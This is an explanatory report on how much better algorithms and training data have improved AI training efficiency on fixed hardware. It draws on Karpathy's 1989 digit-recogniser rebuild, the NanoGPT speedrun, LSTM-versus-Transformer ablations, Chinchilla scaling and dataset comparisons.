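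Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what the same computation could achieve with better methods. ResNet-50, a 2015 network, reached 92.9 per cent after 90 passes, using about five times as much computation as AlexNet. By 2019, an EfficientNet could match ResNet-50 with a tenth of its computation, or about half of AlexNet's. The computation AlexNet used to reach 79.1 per cent in 2012 was therefore more than enough to reach 92.9 per cent in 2019, with about a third as many errors. Whether the 2012 machine could have done this in the same time also depends on its memory and on how well the new designs suit its chips.

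### A digit recogniser from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much newer methods could have improved an old network. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the network, which had 9,760 parameters, in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It trained on 7,291 small images for three days on a workstation and then misread 102 of 2,007 test images, or 5 per cent.

Karpathy rebuilt the network as closely as he could. The original images have apparently been lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, and his version made 82 errors. He then added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989, and kept the network at about its original size:

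| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error for training | 87 |
| With a modern rule for adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| With training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| With dropout and a simpler response function for the neurons | 32 |

Dropout switches off some of the neurons at random during training, so the network cannot rely on memorised details. The fall from 82 to 32 errors is too large to be chance, though a difference of ten errors between two rows could be. The last version needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so the 1989 workstation would have needed almost 12 days instead of three. Karpathy found that more passes with the original recipe brought no substantial improvement. The finished network reads a digit as fast as before.

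After this, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A small version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worse than the old type of network. More data did help. With 50,000 training images, the original recipe made 54 errors and the modern one 24. But 100 passes through the larger set would mean processing about 30 times as many images as in 1989, counting repeats, which would take roughly three months on the workstation. Karpathy concluded that further large gains would have required a bigger network, and therefore a faster computer.

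### The NanoGPT speedrun

For language models, the most detailed record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. It grew out of a reconstruction of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In May 2024 Karpathy published code that trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Training took 90 minutes on eight A100s, according to the programmer Willison (2024), and 45 minutes on eight H100s.

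Jordan (2024) made those 45 minutes the first record in *Modded-NanoGPT*. To beat the record, a contestant must reach the same loss, 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, in less time. Contestants may change the model and the training method but not the stream of training text, and they must repeat the run often enough to show that the result isn't luck.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the fastest time was about 86 seconds. By June, human contestants had reached 79.7 seconds. On 11 June, the company Recursive announced a faster run in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), achieved by a system that proposes and tests changes to the training code by itself. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives the new time as 77.5 seconds, and Wang (2026) gives it as 77.34. By both figures, the same eight chips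 now complete the training about 35 times as fast as in May 2024.

The largest steps came early. Jordan did not count the operations for each record, so the last column is a judgment based on how each change works.

| Change | Record in minutes | Time saved | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, new way of encoding word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 30% | Fewer operations |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 21% | Fewer operations |
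| Several updates to the model's design | 22.3 → 15.2 | 32% | Mostly fewer operations |
| Muon's calculations shared among the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | 14% | Faster execution |
| New version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 → 12.0 | 8% | Faster execution |
| Shortcuts between layers, with smaller adjustments | 10.8 → 8.2 | 24% | Fewer operations |
| FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 30% | Both |

FlexAttention is a tool for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. It lets programmers choose which tokens the model compares, and it computes those comparisons efficiently.

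Muon is an optimizer, a rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. For each matrix of parameters, training produces a matrix G of suggested changes, in which a few directions tend to dominate. Mathematicians can write any such matrix as G = U S Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of each direction. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, so that all directions count about equally. The exact calculation would be too slow. Muon instead scales G down to a matrix X and repeats the following step five times:

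X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The strengths end up close to 1 when a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Jordan reports that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text as one trained with the usual optimizer, and that training takes less than 2 per cent more time.

### Fewer operations and faster execution

The two kinds of saving enter the training time separately:

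training time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. It can't exceed 1, so a machine that already runs at half its peak speed can gain at most a factor of two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about all tuning for particular hardware, and adds that much of this work only keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster, which isn't needed on an old machine. Reductions in the number of operations have no such obvious limit.

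In the speedrun, most of the gain came from needing fewer operations. In early 2025, the record reached three minutes, a fifteenth of the original time, and training used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about 14 times fewer. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record and concluded that everything other than the reduction in operations sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026.

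That estimate seems low, because the gains from sharing Muon's calculations, upgrading PyTorch and switching some calculations to a 16-bit format alone multiply to 1.33. Either the estimate leaves something out, or other changes made the chips less efficient and cancelled part of this gain.

A list from a later stage shows how hard it is to separate savings due to fewer operations from savings due to faster execution. After several months near three minutes, the record fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds in the second half of 2025. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one of the contestants credits about 19 seconds of savings to machine learning and 9 to engineering. But one of the largest items under machine learning is a change that updates some parameters only every second step, which saves about 4 seconds because the chips exchange data less often. One second under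 engineering comes from computing only half of a symmetric matrix, which reduces the number of operations. Grouped by their effect, the savings are closer to 15 seconds from fewer operations and 13 from faster execution.

Execution improved more before the contest began, and Karpathy's starting code already included most of the usual tuning. Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and 2024. After he allowed for cheaper chips and fewer operations, there was still a drop in cost by a factor of roughly 2.25, but his inputs are so uncertain that the true factor could be close to 1.

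METR cites another analyst, Parker Whitfill, who puts the total training speed-up on fixed hardware since 2019 at a factor of 707. Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 27 to 41 over seven years. Much of Whitfill's figure must therefore come from other improvements, including 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a program that computes attention with less traffic to and from memory. Some older chips can't use all of these improvements. For example, a record from January 2025 relies partly on an 8-bit number format that the H100 supports but the older A100 doesn't.

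### Transfer to other models and machines

Part of the contest's progress applies only to one model on one machine. For instance, the program ran slower with 64 values in one set of control values than with 56 or 72. The contestant who found this saved about 1.5 seconds and suspected that the cause was how eight chips divide the values. The contest's timing also excludes preparation. In early 2025 the software needed around five minutes to compile the program before the first run, which was longer than the run itself. Jordan eventually banned a setting that saved about three seconds of timed training but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

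Jordan concedes that some of the methods are unlikely to work on larger models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. To test this, he applied the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the same recipe had made training the small model three to four times as fast. These measures differ, so the comparison is rough. Gundlach, who measured loss, also found similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small model. According to METR, Muon has since been used to train two much larger models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

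The contest's pace also overstates how much algorithms improve each year. A factor of 31 in 22 months is about 6.5 a year, but the contest started from what was essentially a 2019 design. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants took directly from existing papers and software, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to new inventions. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets a factor of 1.61 a year, close to what the ablation study he worked on implies for models of this size. The rules exclude better training text, so these figures leave out any gain from data.

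The contestants show little sign of running out of improvements. In July, METR (2026) found that the average percentage gain per record had stayed about the same since January 2025. From interviews with two frequent contestants, METR estimated that a further 1 per cent gain takes around 16 hours of work. It had expected this effort to grow over time. METR calls its estimates highly uncertain.

### Higher scores on the same machine

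Every record in the speedrun ends at the same loss of 3.28, so the 2026 models are no more capable than the 2024 ones, and all of them are far weaker than current systems. The contest does not measure what loss the eight chips could reach if they ran the newest recipe for the original 45 minutes.

If the recipe kept its 35-fold advantage over a longer run, the part of the loss above the floor would fall by roughly 16 per cent under the scaling law, with the same illustrative exponent of 0.05 as before. It might not keep that advantage, because contestants chose the settings for a run of little more than a minute, and a model limited to 124 million parameters would gain less and less from more text. The owner would probably have to train a larger model and tune the recipe again.

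Recursive's announcement also covers a contest that does measure this, in which entrants try to reach the lowest loss with a fixed training budget. BestHub gives the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Starting from a plain transformer, Recursive's system cut this by about 12 per cent, from 1.059 to 0.9344. The best earlier entry from the public had reached 0.9372. From another starting point, the system reached 0.9109. These are the company's own results for small models.

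## Language-model experiments: which gains depend on scale

The image-recognition comparison and the speedrun each measured progress at one level of performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether new methods help small and large training runs equally. An earlier statistical estimate from released models was that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but nobody could say which inventions accounted for the gain. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that most of it comes from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, how much new software helps an old machine depends on how big the machine is. The figures below come from the paper's current version, whose totals differ from those of earlier versions.

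### Reverting one component at a time

To measure what individual inventions contribute, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or revert one component of a system at a time. They started with a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a poor result they chose because every version could reach it. A Transformer needs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, which takes an H100 about one second at top speed.

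| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU response function | GeLU response function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

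Normalisation keeps the numbers that pass between layers in a steady range, and position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens.

People often multiply such gains, so a twofold gain and a threefold gain count as sixfold. To test this, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with the older response function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network described below. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a total of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They compare a modern model with one old part to a modern car with a Model T engine, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Reverting one component at a time therefore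 exaggerates what each contributed.

The size of this shortfall depends on the measurement method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, and 2.7 is closer than 1.33 to the predicted 3.55.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other people's work for three improvements they could not test well at this size: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the estimate of 22,000.

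### The gap between LSTMs and Transformers

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks were standard in language modelling before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores what came before in a fixed-size memory, which it updates at every step. A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses attention to compare each new token with them directly. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a parallel chip busier, though a FLOP count does not include that advantage. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

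Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia released in 2017. For each type they fitted a scaling law, with these constants A and exponents α:

| Model | Constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
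| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements that separate them help about equally at every size in this range. A Transformer trained with the older SGD optimizer also had about the same slope as one trained with AdamW. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows and the gap to the Transformer widens. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to the size of notable training runs in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

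### Matching an old run or using the whole machine

When two methods have different exponents, the gain depends on whether the owner of a machine wants to match an old result or to get the best possible new one. Let the part of the loss above the floor be a · C⁻ᵅ with the old method and b · C⁻ᵝ with the new one, where C is the compute. To match an old run of size C, the new method needs an amount X for which

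b · X⁻ᵝ = a · C⁻ᵅ

Solving for X gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), so the saving is

C / X = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

Now suppose the owner spends the whole budget C on the new method. The old method would need an amount Y to do as well, where a · Y⁻ᵅ = b · C⁻ᵝ. The new run is therefore worth this many times its compute under the old method:

Y / C = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and both formulas give the same constant. If α and β differ, the results can be far apart. For example, with hypothetical values of a = b, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and C = 10⁴ units, the new method matches the old run with 100 units, or 100× less compute. With all 10⁴ units, it reaches a loss for which the old method would need 10⁸ units, or 10,000× more compute.

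The 10,000× figure is the relevant one for fixed hardware, because it describes what the same machine can achieve in the same time. The saving from matching the old result is smaller, because that takes only a small run, and the new method has less of an advantage in small runs.

The next table applies both formulas to the published curves for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer. Running at peak speed, a single H100 would take ten seconds to perform the compute in the first row and 116 days to perform the compute in the last. The last two rows assume far more compute than the experiments used.

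| Compute in FLOP | Saving when a Transformer matches an LSTM run of this size | Worth of a Transformer run of this size in LSTM compute | Fall in the loss above the floor on the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7× | 14× | 16% |
| 10¹⁸ | 22× | 62× | 24% |
| 10²⁰ | 70× | 280× | 31% |
| 10²² | 220× | 1,290× | 38% |

Gundlach and colleagues formally define a compute-equivalent gain as the saving in compute, but their extrapolated totals fit the other measure, the gain from new methods on a fixed run. They put the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers at 1,309× for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model of 2023. The rounded curves give about 1,400× for the gain on a fixed run and only 230× for the saving. Their large totals therefore estimate what new methods add to a large, fixed amount of compute.

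### Dividing compute between the model and its text

The other scale-dependent gain they identified is the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text to the Chinchilla rule. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) let model size grow as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute goes into a model about five times as large and about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and replaced both exponents with roughly 0.5.

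Hoffmann et al. (2022) tested their rule for dividing compute between model size and training text by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. It did better on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also takes much less compute to run. This comparison is one of the few direct measurements of how much capability a large model can gain without more training compute.

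In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace much of the error in Kaplan's rule to embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of their counts and worked with small models, where embeddings make up a large share of the total. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, embeddings are half the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 Chinchilla result under Kaplan's 2020 conditions, the exponent for model size was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

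*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) removed the errors one by one in actual training runs. It first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size. The exponent fell to 0.70 after counting the compute of the last layer, to 0.60 after correcting the warm-up at the start of training, and to 0.52 after tuning the optimizer. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), questioned some of the constants in the 2022 law but supported equal growth.

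To estimate the gain, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the 2022 law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, the law gives

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

Under Kaplan's rule, N is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D is about 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range of the 2020 experiments, the two rules do almost equally well. The 2022 rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. For 2023-sized runs the saving is 3.7×, while a fixed run is worth about 7× by the same formulas. These numbers assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

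### The estimated total

For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360× over LSTMs. The move from LSTMs to Transformers under Kaplan's rule contributes 352×, the better division of compute 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, most of which is the 2× they allow for mixture-of-experts models. They exclude better data and better ways of splitting text because the estimates are too uncertain. Because the factors multiply, they calculate each one's share of the total using logarithms. On this measure, the change of architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, architecture and the division of compute, together account for 88 per cent.

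For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms is only about 20×. Moore's law would improve hardware 32-fold in ten years, so at this scale better chips would have helped more than better algorithms.

The large total has changed from version to version. When MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where the work was done, announced the first version, it gave the two scale-dependent changes a share of 91 per cent, calculated for a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from the research group Forethought, puts the total in that version at about 21,400×. In the abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× for 2012 to 2023. Some of the difference comes from the size of the run, since the current curves would give roughly 9,000× if extended to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The rest comes from changes in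 the estimates.

The results for small runs differ much less between versions. Forethought also reports a calculation from the first version that holds compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout and gives a gain of 155×. The current curves give about 160×. In the first version's figures, holding compute at this level lengthens the efficiency doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the remaining progress still comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

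### Other methods tested at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) earlier suggested that the largest advances depend on scale. The paper calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally with little or much compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, until the training run is large.

They first estimated gains from published results. In the paper that introduced the Transformer, the model used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to do about as well as another system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹. From these ratios they estimated a gain of 20 to 50× for the Transformer, somewhat below the 77× that the LSTM curves give for 2017. They estimated 7 to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and classed both advances as compute-dependent. The 11× figure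 is weak evidence because it comes from comparing the chip hours of two complete models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways. Among compute-independent advances, they estimated gains of 1.7× for rotary position encoding and 1.67× for layer normalisation.

They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took divided by the number a modified model needed to reach the same loss. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of attention's intermediate results.

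| Change | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million | Lowest loss at 50 million | Lowest loss at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.799 | 3.542 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.846 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.886 | 3.418 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 | 3.725 | 3.498 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 | 3.725 | 3.398 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 | 3.656 | 3.287 |

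Sanderson and colleagues consider their classification confirmed because the two kinds of attention harm the small model but barely harm the larger one. But neither kind produces a measured compute saving at either size. The combination whose gain should not depend on compute also loses almost half of that gain when the model roughly doubles in size.

The same runs look different when compared by loss. The combination lowers the loss by 0.143 at 50 million parameters and by 0.255 at 110 million, so its benefit over a fixed number of steps grew with model size. At the larger size, sparse attention also ends with a lower loss than the unmodified model. By the team's definition, any version that does this within the 50,000 steps should have a gain of at least 1, so the published gain of 0.96 is inconsistent with its final loss. With only two model sizes and this inconsistency, the experiment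 can't establish how any of these methods scale.

FlashAttention left the number of steps almost unchanged but cut the training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the small model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. This gain would not show up in a count of FLOP.

Henry Josephson, a member of the team, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he concludes that researchers need large computers to discover such methods as well as to use them, which matters for forecasts of automated AI research. He also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed although fewer groups can now afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens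 or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to show that a method works even if it fails on a single chip.

### Weak points in the evidence

Gundlach and colleagues base all their conclusions about 2023-sized runs on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI objected to this in the first version of the paper, which drew conclusions about runs of up to 10²³ FLOP from LSTM experiments that stayed under 10¹⁷. How strongly a gain depends on scale may itself change with scale, and experiments on tiny models can't show whether it does.

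The team tested how much the total changes if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger. The total ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held at its measured value, and from 17× to over two million if it is not. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the gain in every case, so the conclusion about where the gain comes from is more robust than the estimate of its size. The estimate of about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP does not have this problem because it requires hardly any extrapolation.

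Poor tuning of the LSTM could also explain part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for both LSTMs and Transformers, and they used one LSTM layer because two did worse. But in one of their checks, turning off dropout alone lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that researchers took years to find good settings for large Transformers, and that similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

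The training texts, by contrast, probably favoured the LSTM because they were only 128 tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs do as well as Transformers on the early tokens of a 1,024-token text but fall behind on later ones. However, training carried the LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept it from learning connections across longer spans.

A redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, does much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared their xLSTM with a Llama 2-style Transformer. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute they tested, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to the square of the length as in a Transformer, so the same amount of compute can train a larger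 model. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code.

This result shows that a network can process text one token at a time and still scale well. The xLSTM is a new method, so the result doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2012 would have scaled well with better settings. The xLSTM is one more possible gain from software for somebody with an old machine.

The constant 2× for mixture-of-experts is probably too low for large runs. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the advantage over ordinary dense models grows with compute and with the share of parameters left idle for each token. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them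 active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on a trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study in which the gain was 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and also grew with scale.

If the right factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 7, the total rises from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×. An older machine might not get this gain, because it has to store the idle parameters too. At two bytes per parameter, the sparse model takes up 35 gigabytes and the dense one 12.

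Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Sanderson and colleagues tested better training data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, but better data might. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning after the initial training probably also works better on larger models, but finds no conclusive evidence.

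### Rapid progress or none

When a method's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same recipe, while compute grows at its historical rate of about 4.1× a year. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency gain rises by about 63 per cent a year, only because the training runs get larger. Compared with dense Transformers, the team assumes a constant gain of 2×, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

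On a fixed machine, compute doesn't grow, so a given recipe brings its whole gain when the owner adopts it. The size of that gain depends on the methods the owner used before. Suppose an owner with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for a training run switches to the methods of 2023. By the team's figures, matching that run with LSTMs would take 3,360× as much compute. An owner who already had an early Transformer and followed Kaplan's rule would gain about 10×, including a factor of 3.7 from dividing compute better between model size and training data. An owner who had already divided compute well would gain only the remaining 2.6×, before any improvement in data or post-training.

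The team's average of about 2.1× growth a year from 2012 to 2023 is therefore a poor forecast for this owner's next year, because it includes the effect of ever larger runs. It could be too high or too low. Forethought points out that each increase in compute may make new methods worthwhile that nobody could have noticed on smaller machines. Developers reached today's largest scales only recently, so researchers have had little time to look for the methods that work best there.

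## Experiments on training data and distillation

The language-model experiments described so far either used the same training text for old and new methods or left the gains from better text out of their totals. Better text is also software progress, and an old machine can train on it as easily as a new one. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates the effect of better methods from that of better text. They trained small models using combinations of old and new methods and old and new collections of text.

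### Old and new methods, old and new text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. A recipe consists of the network's design, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model of 2025. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Makers of recent collections also filter them much more carefully, for example with a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

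The researchers compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different kinds of text. Their training runs used 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and an H100 at top speed would finish the largest in under three hours. They calculated each gain by dividing the compute used for an older result by the compute that a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

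At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain, which multiply to 44×. But when the researchers changed both at once, they measured a gain of only 1.57× a year (error range 1.49 to 1.65), or about 15× over six years. The 15× figure is the better one for a hardware owner who adopts both.

The gap is easy to miss because improvements to the data and the recipe hardly interfere with each other. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the researchers could explain 88 per cent of the variation in scores by adding a fixed number of points for the data and another for the recipe. However, when score gains add, the corresponding compute savings multiply only if every halving of compute lowers the score by the same number of points.

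Suppose new data adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. The saving depends on how many times the owner can halve the compute before the score falls back to its old level. If each halving lowers the score by 1.5 points, the data allows four halvings (16×), the recipe two (4×), and both together six (64×, or 16 times 4). If the fifth and later halvings each lower the score by 3 points instead, the separate savings stay at 16× and 4×, but both improvements together allow only five halvings, a saving of 32×.

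Like the savings in the LSTM comparison, the 15× figure is a reduction in the compute needed to match an old result. The researchers did not work out how much compute the 2019 combination would need to match a full-length run with the 2025 combination, so the gain from using the whole machine could be larger or smaller than 15×.

### What larger runs might change

How training datasets compare depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Tests of programming or problem solving would probably have favoured other collections.

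They also expect clean data to matter less for large models. A small model wastes some of its limited capacity on bad text, while a large one may be able to absorb nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, and repeating it many times works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

But larger runs also need more text. The Chinchilla law implies a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs roughly 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP needs about 210 billion, 23 times the whole collection. The owner of a large machine would therefore benefit from the newer collections for their size alone.

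The 3.7× for recipes may understate their importance too. The researchers think many model changes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. Runs of a few hours don't measure that benefit. All the models also used GPT-2's tokenizer and a text length of 2,048 tokens, so the figure excludes any gain from better tokenizers or longer texts. Because tuning was limited, the researchers consider the figure less certain than its error range suggests.

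For training data, they mainly tested better selections of existing web text. They did not test synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate, or material that experts write for AI companies. Companies now use both heavily.

### The argument that most progress comes from data

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, had proposed a similar experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. It would train models with 2022 and 2025 methods on 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute. He expected the data to account for most of the gain. Forecasters usually credit algorithms with all the progress that compute can't explain. He thinks they should count data separately, because few recent changes to algorithms had a large effect.

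Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models, which has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. He attributes this to Qwen3's training text, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. He also points to Microsoft's small Phi models, which improved substantially at fixed size and compute, and to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenues of around $1 billion.

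He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations. A pupil who has prepared for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted one who has never seen an exam. Llama 2 is probably still better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If he is right, an old machine could gain a lot on tasks the new data covers and little on others.

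Millidge says that he offers no detailed evidence. The comparison with Llama 2 also does not hold compute fixed, since Qwen3's training text is larger as well as better. The 2026 experiment supports him more directly. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two separate gains combined, even though the experiment used none of the synthetic data that he considers so important. However, its runs were small.

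Epoch AI finds the argument plausible and regards synthetic data and distillation as its strongest part. But Epoch AI is not convinced that data can explain all of the progress, because some statistical studies tried to exclude models that had learned from other models and still found very fast progress.

Readers also disagreed over what the ablation study of model components implies. Its first version explained all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000× estimate without any contribution from data, which seems to leave little room for Millidge's view. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor of the study, replied that the team does not claim that data fills the remaining gap, or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. The study measures loss on a fixed kind of text, and data that prepares a model for mathematics problems may raise its benchmark scores considerably while hardly changing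 that loss.

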